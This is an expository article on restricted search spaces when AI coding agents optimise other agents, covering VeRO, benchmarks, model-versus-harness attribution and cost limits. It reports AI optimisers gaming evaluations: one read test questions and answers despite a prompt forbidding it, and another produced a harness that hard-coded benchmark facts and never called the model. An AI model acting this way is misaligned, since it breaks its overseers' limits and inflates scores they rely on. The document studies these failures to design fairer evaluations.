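# Restricted search spaces in automated agent improvement: limits on models, services and files

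## How one agent improves another, and what a restricted search space is

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and gives it tools, such as a search engine or a database, so that the model can work through a task in many steps. Engineers have mostly improved agents by hand. They run the agent, read the record of what it did, reword an instruction or repair a tool, and run it again. In automated agent improvement, a second AI system does this work. This system is now usually a coding agent that can read and rewrite a whole codebase. The people who set it up decide what it may change, and the versions of the agent it is allowed to produce make up a restricted search space. The limits typically cover which language models the improved agent may run on, which outside services and software kits it may use, and which files the improving system may read or write.

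Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) set several coding agents to improve an agent that answers an online shop's customers. They used *VeRO*, a Scale AI framework in which agents optimise other agents. Running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the original agent scored 0.38 out of 1 on the retail part of TAU-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Running on Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the rest of the program unchanged, it scored 0.57 and 0.59 in two measurements. A system that may edit any line of the program can get that gain by changing the model's name.

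The model's name is usually easy to find in an agent's code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) gave their agent-designing system a framework of fewer than 100 lines, in which the model is a default argument, `model='gpt-3.5-turbo-0125'`. Changing that name sends every call that relies on the default to another model. If the new model is stronger, this may be a good edit for a company willing to pay for it, but it is no evidence that the coding agent knows how to improve agents.

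### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one exact saved version of those weights. The digits 0125 in the name above mark a dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the full name comes much closer to identifying a checkpoint than "GPT-3.5" would.

The harness is everything in an agent except the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory, and the control code that decides what happens next. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a stateful program that wraps a language model and determines what context the model receives at each step. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), writes an agent at time $t$ as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights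 and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold. The harness matters a good deal to performance. *Meta-Harness* cites a sixfold difference on one benchmark between harnesses around the same model.

The agent being improved is the target agent, and the model it runs on is the target model. The optimiser is the system that proposes and tests changes. Some papers call it the proposer, the meta agent or the coding agent. The optimiser has its own language model, which usually differs from the target model. In most of the VeRO experiments, for example, the optimiser ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the target agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

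### The improvement loop

In a typical round, the optimiser reads the target agent's code, some sample tasks, and the traces of earlier runs. A trace is the full log of one attempt, with every prompt, tool call, answer and error. The optimiser uses this material to guess why the agent fails, then edits the code and requests an evaluation. The new version attempts a batch of tasks, and a scoring function marks the results. If the score has dropped, the optimiser can restore the previous version. It repeats this process until it has used all its permitted evaluations.

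In one VeRO run, for example, the target agent solved tasks in a computer terminal, and 11 of its 89 attempts had crashed with the same error. The optimiser read the traces and found that the target model occasionally wrote a tool call as plain text where the program expected a structured record. It added a type check in five places and shortened the output that each command could return. The crashes stopped, but most of the affected tasks then failed in some other way. Over the whole set, the agent passed 30 tasks, up from 27, with ten new successes and seven new failures. Nobody could have predicted that result from the edit alone, so the loop needs the scoring step.

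Methods differ in what they do with a change that doesn't help. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tries each new version on a small batch of tasks and adds it to the pool of candidates only if it beats the version it came from. In VeRO, the optimiser can either roll back the change or carry on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps nearly every version. It discards a version only if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, on the theory that a mediocre version may later lead to a good one. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also stores all working versions in a tree, and chooses which branch to extend by weighing its score against how often the search has already built on it.

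The data used to choose the final version of an agent should differ from the data used to judge it. For the shop agent, Ursekar and colleagues used 100 training tasks, which the optimiser could study, 20 validation tasks for picking the best version, and 115 held-out test tasks. They explain in a March 2026 blog post that they ran the test set only twice per search, on the starting version and on the chosen version, so that the search could not adapt to the test tasks.

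### The problem in symbols

Ursekar and colleagues state what the optimiser is looking for in one line:

$$\mathbf{A}^* = \underset{\mathbf{A} \in \mathcal{A}_r}{\operatorname{argmax}} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}},\, \mathcal{E},\, \mathbf{A}} \big[ \mathcal{E}(\mathbf{A}(x)) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_{\mathcal{E}} \leq B$$

In the formula, $x is one task instance, such as a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes. $\mathbf{A}$ is one version of the target agent, a program that turns $x$ into an output $\mathbf{A}(x)$, which includes the final answer and the trace. The evaluation function $\mathcal{E}$ gives that output a score between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ (a different E) means the average over tasks from the held-out test set $\mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}$ and over random variation, because the same agent may answer the same customer differently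 from one run to the next, and a scoring function that uses a language model may score the same answer differently. "Argmax" selects the agent with the highest average score, which is called $\mathbf{A}^*$. On the right, $n_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the number of evaluations the optimiser has requested, and $B$ is the most it may request.

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all valid agent programs, which in VeRO means Python programs that call language models and give them tools. $\mathbf{A}$ must belong to the restricted search space $\mathcal{A}_r$, the part of $\mathcal{A}$ that obeys the restrictions $r$. Ursekar and colleagues include four kinds of limit in $r$: permitted model checkpoints, allowed APIs (the interfaces through which a program calls outside services), requirements about SDKs (the software kits on which developers build), and file-access permissions. For the shop agent, the limits might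 be to run only on GPT-4.1 mini, to call the shop's own order tools but no web search, to build on the kit that the company already maintains, and to leave the scoring code alone.

Because the restricted space $\mathcal{A}_r$ lies inside the full space $\mathcal{A}$, restricting the search can lower the best attainable score but never raise it. Ursekar and colleagues accept this possible loss to make comparisons fair, rule out trivial solutions and respect the constraints of real deployments.

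The four limits differ in kind, although the notation doesn't distinguish them. A rule about checkpoints applies to the finished program, so anyone with the source code can, at least in principle, check which model it calls. A rule about reading files applies to what the optimiser does. Two optimisers could submit identical programs even if one had worked out a useful rule from the training tasks and the other had copied it from the test answers. So $r$ has to limit how the optimiser arrives at a program as well as which programs it may submit, and inspecting the final code can only partly establish whether the optimiser complied.

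Nobody can compute $\mathbf{A}^*$, since there are infinitely many Python programs and each evaluation costs money. The practical aim is lift, the improved agent's score minus the starting agent's score:

$$\text{lift}(\mathbf{A}^+) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{A}^+(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}(x))\big], \qquad x \sim \mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$$

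Here $\mathbf{A}^{\text{base}}$ is the starting agent and $\mathbf{A}^+$ is an improved version. The optimiser looks for the $\mathbf{A}^+$ with the greatest lift, under the same two conditions as before: $\mathbf{A}^+$ must belong to $\mathcal{A}_r$, and the search may use no more than $B$ evaluations. Lift is more informative than a final score when tasks vary in difficulty. The VeRO starting agents scored 0.07 on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of research, and 0.87 on a set of mathematics problems, so a final score of 0.80 would be a large gain on GAIA but a loss in mathematics. However, an agent that starts at 0.87 can gain at most 0.13, however good the optimiser is. Lift also doesn't show where the gain comes from. Replacing the shop agent's GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a lift of about 0.2 with the harness unchanged, and only the condition $\mathbf{A}^+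 \in \mathcal{A}_r$ rules out that solution.

The second formula averages over the training set $\mathcal{D}^{\text{train}}$, whereas the first averages over the test set. The optimiser can use only the scores it is allowed to see, but the goal is an agent that does well on tasks that played no part in the search. Scores on the two sets of tasks can diverge widely. In one VeRO run on the mathematics problems, the validation score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 with no matching gain in the test score.

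### Budget, view, advice and the optimiser's own model

Papers on this subject describe several other settings that limit or steer an optimiser, and it is easy to take them for parts of the search space. Ursekar and colleagues keep them apart by writing one step of the search as

$$\mathbf{A}_{t+1} = S\big(f(\{\mathbf{A}_i, \tau_i\}_{i=0}^{t}),\, C\big)$$

An optimiser $S$ produces the next version $\mathbf{A}_{t+1}$ from some advice $C$ and a view $f$ of all earlier versions $\mathbf{A}_i$ and their traces $\tau_i$. None of these terms, nor the budget $B$, determines which programs are legitimate.

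The evaluation budget limits how often the optimiser may have a version scored. It is separate from the rules about models and files, so an optimiser can break those rules while staying within budget, or overspend while following them. The unit of budget varies between studies. In the main VeRO experiments, the budget $B$ was 8 evaluations, each on a whole set of tasks, which came to about 400 to 800 runs of the target agent. For the terminal tasks, where a single pass over the set cost about $180, the researchers counted individual tasks instead. Hong and colleagues allow 15 candidate versions and run each one five times over the validation tasks. None of these counts includes the tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) that the optimiser itself uses, so two optimisers with equal budgets can differ widely in cost.

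The view of past results, $f$, determines which earlier versions the optimiser can look up and in how much detail. Changing $f$ can make a large difference even when the set of permitted programs stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested this on a text-classification task under three conditions, all of which let the optimiser write the same harnesses. When the optimiser could read the code and scores of earlier candidates, the median harness it produced reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the median only to 34.9%. Access to the raw traces, which showed what had gone wrong, raised it to 50.0%, and the best single harness went from 41.3% to 56.7%.

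View and restriction overlap in one place, the handling of test data. Hiding the test answers narrows what the optimiser can see, as $f$ does, but Ursekar and colleagues list "no test data access" among the limits that define $\mathcal{A}_r$, and the file permissions in $r$ serve the same purpose. It seems best to count hiding the answers as a restriction, because it is meant to exclude agents built from them, whereas a coarse summary of past scores only makes the search slower.

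Advice, $C$, covers the task description, the documentation and any tips in the optimiser's prompt. VeRO includes examples of both advising against a change and ruling it out. One of its prompt templates discouraged the optimiser from adding complex new tools, but an optimiser that ignored the tip would still have produced a legitimate agent. In another configuration, called Resources Only, the researchers removed the tool for writing files, which put new tools outside the search space and let the optimiser change only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters.

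A prohibition in a prompt nominally defines the restricted search space $\mathcal{A}_r$ but does not enforce it. For one experiment without technical safeguards, Ursekar and colleagues wrote into the prompt that the optimiser should not change the underlying model or look at test data. The optimiser still printed test questions together with their answers.

The optimiser's own model is part of $S$. Ursekar and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex as optimisers, while the target agent always ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 design agents that ran on GPT-3.5, to save money. The two roles can have different models even when an agent edits itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the coding benchmark Polyglot, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while rewriting its code and on OpenAI's o3-mini while being tested. A rule that fixes the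 target model therefore still lets people use the strongest optimiser they can afford. But the rule has to stop the target agent from calling the optimiser's model when it runs, because that would in effect change the target model.

### What optimisers may edit, from prompts to whole harnesses

The earliest optimisers of this kind could change only text, so they had little opportunity to break a rule about models. DSPy, a 2023 system for building programs out of language-model calls, searches over instructions and worked examples and leaves the program's structure unchanged. GEPA also changes only prompts, although Agrawal and colleagues define the general problem more broadly. They look for the pair $\langle \Pi, \Theta \rangle$ with the best average score within a budget of $B$ runs, where $\Pi$ is all of a system's prompts and $\Theta$ is all of its model weights. This lets them compare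 prompt-writing with training on equal terms, but GEPA itself keeps $\Theta$ fixed.

Hu and colleagues define a search space as the set of agents a method can represent and therefore discover. A method that changes only prompts, for example, will never find an agent with a different workflow. To avoid this limit, they described the whole agent in code. Python can express any computation, so in theory the search can reach every possible agent, with any prompts, tools and order of steps. In practice, their optimiser wrote a single function inside the small framework with the default model name.

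Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, took a similar approach to workflows, which they treat as graphs. Each node is one call to a language model, and code connects the nodes. A node's parameters are the model, the prompt, the temperature and the output format, so the full search space includes every possible assignment of models to nodes. They then fix the model, temperature and format, and search only over prompts and connecting code. They do this for efficiency, not fairness. *AFlow* is a useful example because it defines the choice of model as an ordinary variable before fixing it.

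In 2026, methods began to search over complete harnesses. In Meta-Harness, each candidate is a one-file Python program that controls prompting, retrieval, memory and the sequence of calls, and the optimiser may rewrite all of it. VeRO gives the optimiser the target agent's code repository, within the limits of $r$. The candidates in HarnessFlow are also entire codebases. Hong and colleagues argue for this breadth with the example of adding a step in which the agent verifies its work. The agent may then need to remember more and stop under different conditions, and a method that can edit only one component at a time will struggle to make those changes together.

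The trend towards broader search spaces has exceptions. GEPA, which has a narrower search space, appeared a year after Hu and colleagues had put whole agents into code. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) went back to a harness made of written instructions on who does what, who tells whom and in which order, because searching over many executable candidates costs more than an ordinary user can spend on one task.

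In this work the target model has mostly been fixed by definition. Lee and colleagues begin the Meta-Harness objective with "let M denote a fixed language model" and maximise over the harness $H$ alone. Hong and colleagues start from "a fixed model m". *AutoDesign* (2026), which optimises harnesses for design work, uses the same clause, and *HERO* (2026) keeps it when it runs Meta-Harness for comparison. In these papers, agents with a different model are outside the search space from the start, whereas VeRO starts from all agent programs and then excludes some. I think VeRO's approach describes a coding agent's work more accurately, because the model name is just another string in the files the agent works on.

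### When the optimiser trains the model

Changing the harness is one of two ways to improve an agent. The other, which Ren and colleagues call foundation model improvement, is to change the model's weights and leave the harness as it is. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well coding agents can do this. The agent acting as optimiser receives a small base model (one trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant), a target benchmark, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours. It finds or writes its own training data, chooses its own training method, and submits a checkpoint at the end.

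The optimiser's product in PostTrainBench is a new checkpoint, so the rules cannot hold the checkpoint fixed, but they do require the optimiser to fine-tune only the base model it received. It also may not train on the benchmark's test data or modify the evaluation code. PostTrainBench fixes the harness, which is free to vary in VeRO. Rank and colleagues fix the prompt templates in the evaluation so that any gain comes "through training alone".

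The permitted set consists of all checkpoints that one can produce from the given base model by training on permitted data within ten hours. Like the rule about reading test answers, this restricts how a result is produced. The shape of the weights can't show whether a file belongs to the set, because a finished model from the same family, which anyone can download, has weights of the same shape.

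Work on this second setting has grown quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that give the optimiser more structure, such as a tree of data-preparation attempts or explicit workflows for planning, training and evaluation. The paper adds a large supply of practice tasks meant to train a model to do post-training.

The two settings can also be combined. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system in which a single 8-billion-parameter model learns both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness, without an outside optimiser. Its weights and harness change together, so neither "keep the model fixed" nor "keep the harness fixed" works as a rule. Limits on such a system would have to specify the starting checkpoint, the data it may learn from and the files it may rewrite. The choice of files needs particular care because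 the editable harness includes code that evaluates the system's work, which VeRO and PostTrainBench both put off limits.

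## Why the search is restricted

Ursekar and colleagues give three separate reasons for restricting the search, and these support different limits. Fairness requires equal rules but doesn't determine what they should be. The concern about trivial solutions applies mostly to the choice of model, and production constraints differ between companies.

### Fair comparison

Written out with its premises, the argument from fairness is:

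1. A study ranks optimisers by the scores of the agents they produce.
2. An agent's score depends on its model, the services it can call and the number of evaluations behind it, as well as on the optimiser's edits.
3. If two optimisers have different models, services or budgets to work with, the difference between their scores may come from those resources.
4. Therefore the scores rank the optimisers themselves only if all of them work under the same conditions.

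A difference in budget can reverse a result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier papers on harness optimisation had not compared it with plain repetition using the same number of attempts. They gave each method five attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, and averaged the results over three models. A single attempt with the starting harness solved 68.2% of the tasks. Five attempts with that harness, from which the model picked the one it judged best, solved 72.3%, while harness optimisation solved 67.4%.

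In a second experiment, the methods also received feedback on whether each attempt had passed the task's tests. The optimised harness then solved 79.0% of tasks within five attempts, while the starting harness solved 82.0% with the same number. The optimised result would look like a large gain if compared with a single attempt by the starting harness, which solved 67.6%. Repetition doesn't always do better when budgets are matched, however. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games, Wang and colleagues found that adapting the harness to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80%.

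Fairness justifies a common rule but not necessarily a narrow one. If every optimiser may pick any model on the market, none has an unfair advantage, even though the search has no limit on models. The case for naming one model is stronger when a benchmark stays in use for a long time. With an open choice, an optimiser tested in December could pick from stronger models than one tested in March, so it would tend to score higher even if the two were equally good. Researchers could rerun every earlier optimiser whenever a new model came out, but that would cost much more than naming one model.

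### Gains that take no skill

The argument about trivial solutions concerns what a high score is evidence of:

1. The aim of the study is to measure how well an optimiser finds and repairs an agent's weaknesses.
2. An optimiser that may edit the model's name can switch to a stronger model without looking at a single failure.
3. The switch can raise the score as much as a good repair, or more.
4. Therefore, if optimisers may change the model, a high score is not good evidence of skill at repair.

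For a user who wants the best possible agent and is choosing between two finished ones, it makes no difference where the gain came from. If the user can afford the stronger model and no rule forbids it, the agent with the higher score is the better choice.

A user deciding whether to pay for an optimiser needs to know how much of the gain comes from the optimiser and how much from the model. Suppose the user can afford Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that model, the shop agent scores 0.59 before any optimisation and 0.81 with an optimised harness, so the optimiser adds 0.22. An unrestricted search that started at 0.38 on GPT-4.1 mini and ended at 0.81 would show a lift of 0.43. The other 0.21 comes from changing the model, which the user can do without an optimiser. A short script can evaluate the unedited agent once on each of five models and keep the best one.

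Choosing a model takes some judgement, because no model is best at everything. In the VeRO experiments, the unedited agent scored higher on GAIA's research questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.26) than with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (0.15). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored higher with GPT-4.1 (0.74 and 0.75 in two measurements) than with Gemini (0.66 and 0.68). If an agent uses only one model, trying each candidate is enough. The choice becomes a real search problem when an agent makes many separate calls, each of which could go to a different model. Five models and six calls give 15,625 combinations. A study of skill at choosing models would have to leave that choice open and report the results separately from skill at repair.

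Fixing the model also leaves other cheap gains in place. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gain from an optimised harness into three parts:

$$\Delta S = \underbrace{S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{O} + \underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)}_{T} + \underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{G}$$

$S$ is the score, $H_0$ the starting harness and $\hat H$ the optimised one. To get $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$, an AI agent searches the optimised harness for shortcuts that fit only this benchmark and disables them, and a person checks the result. The drop in score, $O$, is overfitting. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the starting harness with as much computation per task as the optimised harness uses, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. $T$ is the gain that extra computation alone would have brought. The remainder, $G$,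 is the most that can count as a general improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and 21 of them showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. In one case Meta-Harness, the method of Lee and colleagues, optimised a harness for a model with 0.8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The harness grew from 66 lines to 503 and solved every task in the search set. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are, and it never called the model, so it didn't break the rule about the target model.

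These percentages apply to the tasks on which the search ran. A held-out test set, which VeRO uses for most of its tasks, removes some of the overfitting, but a shortcut that works throughout a benchmark will also work on its held-out tasks. Crediting the optimiser with a gain therefore requires keeping the model fixed, but that alone isn't enough.

### Agents that a company can run

The production argument starts from what a company wants the agent for:

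1. A company improves an agent in order to put it into service.
2. Contracts, budgets and law often settle which model or vendor the agent may use, what a task may cost, how long a customer may wait and where customers' data may go.
3. An agent that breaks one of these conditions cannot go into service, whatever its score.
4. Therefore the search should leave such agents out, because evaluations spent on them are wasted.

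Teams often start from a model they already have. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of harnesses across models, lists choosing a harness for an existing model among the ordinary situations in which the question of fit arises. But the conditions in premise 2 are not all equally strict. A rule that customer data may not leave the country is absolute, whereas price and waiting time can vary, and a company may well accept a higher price for a better agent.

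Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the three most capable used fewer tokens than the others but still cost two to three times as much per attempt. The extra capability helped most on tasks of medium difficulty and made little difference on the easiest and hardest ones. A company with easy tasks therefore has good reason to require a cheap model, while one with harder tasks might do better to set a maximum price and let the search choose the model within it.

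Specifying the model doesn't control price or waiting time either. In one VeRO case study, an optimiser worked on a fairly sophisticated research agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini throughout. The agent's accuracy on FACTS, a benchmark of factual questions, rose from 64.7% to 70.3%. The optimiser had added retries and several rounds of checking, and the average time per question rose from 27 to 108 seconds. That agent might be unusable for a customer waiting in a chat window. A company that cares about speed has to set a time limit as well as a model.

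Production constraints also change. In *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, Scale AI's summary of the VeRO work, Siegel (2026) notes that models and APIs change in real deployments and calls a fix that works only in its original set-up a liability. The argument from production constraints therefore supports a limit during one search. After changing models, the company has to test the agent again, because harness gains carry over unevenly to other models.

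This argument supports the limits that a particular company faces, but it doesn't justify choosing GPT-4.1 mini over any other model for a public benchmark. The case for fixing a model in a benchmark has to rest on the arguments about fairness and skill.

### VeRO's benchmark study

Ursekar and colleagues applied the restrictions in a study of 120 optimisation runs, with three runs of each of eight optimiser configurations on each of five tasks. The target agent always ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each run was limited to eight evaluations.

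The tasks were GAIA, SimpleQA, the retail part of TAU-Bench, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and MATH (a set of mathematics problems). The researchers made SimpleQA harder by keeping only questions that three strong models had answered wrongly when asked directly. The starting agents were simple. Those for GAIA, GPQA and MATH had no tools, the one for SimpleQA could consult Wikipedia, and the one for TAU-Bench had the tools that come with the benchmark.

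Two of the eight configurations used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once unmodified and once with VeRO's tools for running evaluations and reading traces. Five used VeRO's own small coding agent. Its Default version had the full set of tools and a library of design patterns for agents. The Orchestrator version, which had to delegate the coding to sub-agents, accounted for three configurations, one each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The Resources Only version had no tool for writing files. The eighth configuration was GEPA, which worked on the same components as Resources Only. All the configurations other than Orchestrator ran their optimisers on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

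GPQA had too few questions for a separate validation set, so the researchers picked the final version for that benchmark by training score, which increases the risk of overfitting.

The table compares the results with the unedited agents' scores on other models. Those scores come from a follow-up in which the researchers changed the target model and reran the unedited agents and some of the optimised ones.

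| Task | Unedited, GPT-4.1 mini | Best configuration, average of three runs | Best single run | Unedited, best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | not tested |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 and 0.59 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| SimpleQA | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 and 0.75 (GPT-4.1) |

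On GAIA, changing the model name in the code raised the score as much as the best of eight optimiser configurations did on average. On GPQA the gain was about twice as large, 0.11 against 0.05, and only the best of 24 runs matched it. On retail and SimpleQA the new model matched the best configuration or slightly exceeded it. These results support the premise that switching models can raise the score as much as a good repair.

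The comparison is rough because the optimisers' column shows the best of eight averages, the last column shows the best of a handful of models, and the researchers didn't try the same models on every task. Some model switches brought no gain or lowered the score. For example, the unedited GPQA agent fell from 0.60 to 0.52 with two small open models from the Qwen family. An optimiser that could choose any model would still need to know which ones are stronger, or to try them.

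More optimisation didn't help on GPQA and MATH. Ursekar and colleagues repeated the search with the Default configuration and budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 evaluations. The GPQA score stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 and the MATH score between 0.890 and 0.897, whereas the retail score rose from 0.41 to 0.53. They conclude that the target model's ability limits the scores on the reasoning tasks. The switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this for GPQA, since it raised the score with the harness unchanged. If a study let optimisers change the model, it would find large gains on GPQA, and researchers might credit them to optimisers that had contributed almost nothing.

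### Splitting one gain into model, harness and overlap

For the shop agent, the published figures cover all four combinations of two models and two harnesses:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Optimised harness | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Changing both raises the score by 0.43. The model alone brings 0.21 and the harness alone 0.34, which would add up to 0.55. The difference is the overlap:

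$$\underbrace{0.43}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(0.59 - 0.38)}_{\text{model: } 0.21} + \underbrace{(0.72 - 0.38)}_{\text{harness: } 0.34} + \underbrace{(0.81 - 0.59 - 0.72 + 0.38)}_{\text{overlap: } -0.12}$$

A negative overlap means the two changes partly have the same effect. Clearer instructions may prevent a mistake that the stronger model wouldn't have made anyway.

Because the gains from changing the model and the harness overlap, the credit each gets depends on which is changed first. If the model is changed first, it gets 0.21 and the harness gets 0.22. If the harness is changed first, it gets 0.34 and the model gets 0.09. Averaging the two orders gives 0.28 for the harness and 0.15 for the model, but averaging is only one possible convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which divides the variation in medical benchmark scores in a similar way, counts the whole interaction between model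 and harness as part of the harness's share. Fixing the model avoids the problem because only the harness can change.

Part of the overlap comes from the scale. No score can exceed 1, so gains shrink as an agent approaches that limit. Statisticians often correct for this with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale, the model adds 0.85, the harness 1.43 and both together 1.94. The overlap is −0.35, and its size is 18% of the total gain, compared with 28% on the ordinary scale.

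The figures in this example overstate the harness's contribution. The score of 0.72 is the best of three runs by the Orchestrator configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the average of the three was 0.51. An average run therefore gained 0.13, less than the 0.21 from changing the model. Finding the improved version took luck, but its high score doesn't seem to have been a fluke, since it also did well when the researchers ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.81) and on GPT-4.1 (0.79, up from 0.55).

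The scores are also noisy. Using the lower of the two measurements on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.57, the model's part is 0.19 and the overlap is −0.10. If the scores are treated as independent results on the 115 test tasks, the overlap has a standard error of about 0.08, so its true value could be zero. Scores from smaller samples are noisier still. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one unchanged agent scored 0.733 on 15 retail tasks from the same benchmark, then 0.867 when rerun.

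### How much the model matters in other studies

Other work from 2026 mostly finds that the model matters more than the harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public leaderboards of coding agents. He assumes that the log-odds of an agent solving a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and splits the ability of agent $a$ into three terms:

$$\theta_a = \mu_{\text{model}} + \gamma_{\text{harness}} + \delta_a$$

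The last term is whatever the model and the harness don't explain separately, including their interaction, random variation and unrecorded differences between versions.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so it is nearly impossible to separate the model's influence from the harness's. Bulut therefore looked at the 35 runs in which ten models and ten harnesses overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the last term for 5%. The sample is small, and the uncertainty interval for the model's share runs from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 143 runs and far more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%, with an interval of 82% to 93% for the model. Teams chose their own combinations, so these shares describe the leaderboards but don't establish cause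 and effect.

Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models in both a common harness and its maker's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) studies an agent that improves itself while its underlying model stays fixed. Without the self-improvement methods, four models solved 18, 24, 25 and 28 of 52 SWE-bench tasks. Compared with a control that kept the surrounding machinery but switched the methods off, the methods added five solved tasks on the strongest of these models and four on a fifth model. Sengupta concludes that the underlying model's ability is the dominant effect.

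The gain from the methods is less certain, because each figure comes from a single run. In one variant the method accepted no edits, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, yet it solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29. That difference of seven is larger than the gain of five attributed to the methods.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses, then repeated many of the runs unchanged as a baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. The weakest model solved 10 to 15 of these tasks across the three harnesses, and the strongest solved 36 to 38. Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model but led one of them by 14 points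 with another.

In some controlled comparisons, the harness affects scores more than the model does. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports that changing the harness around one model made a difference of 11.0 points on a 100-point scale, while changing the model within a harness made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same software benchmark in two harnesses.

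These findings are compatible because the relative effects of the model and the harness depend on which ones a study includes. Leaderboards cover models of very different strength and harnesses that engineers have already refined, so the model has the larger effect. One of the *DeltaScience* swaps was between two models from the same family. VeRO's optimisers started from very simple agents, which had far more to gain from a better harness than a mature product does.

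A weak model can also limit what a harness achieves. *HarnessX* (2026) reports the share of tasks that the agent solved after an edit that was supposed to fix them. With strong models and the most productive kinds of edit, the share was 39% to 48%. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, it was about 5% for every kind of edit. In that range a better model makes harness work more effective, so the overlap is positive, whereas it was negative in the shop example.

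### How Evo-Bench separates harness gains from model strength

If the model has such a large influence, a benchmark of optimisers has to do more than keep it constant. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for the chosen model that the harness makes no difference, so optimisers' scores on them differ only by chance. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore selects tasks where the quality of the harness affects the result.

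They began by having four strong models optimise harnesses on a separate set of practice tasks. This produced 73 versions, from which they picked 12 that differed as much as possible. They then ran all 12 on 2,329 candidate tasks, always with the same target model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For each task $x$ they calculated its sensitivity:

$$\text{Sens}(x) = \text{corr}\big(\{m_h(x)\},\; \{Q_h^{(-x)}\}\big)$$

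Here $m_h(x)$ is the score of harness $h$ on task $x$, and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is its average score on all the other tasks. The correlation across the 12 harnesses is high if those that do well in general also do well on this task. If a random half of the harnesses solve a task, its scores vary a lot between harnesses, but its sensitivity is close to zero.

Huang and colleagues discarded 397 tasks with zero or negative sensitivity. They sorted the rest by difficulty and took the most sensitive tasks at each level, which gave them 160 validation tasks and 448 held-out test tasks. In the benchmark itself, every optimiser starts from the same minimal harness, with one tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer. Each optimiser also works through its own harness, which is the same for all of them, and has at most 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. Only the optimiser's model differs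 between runs.

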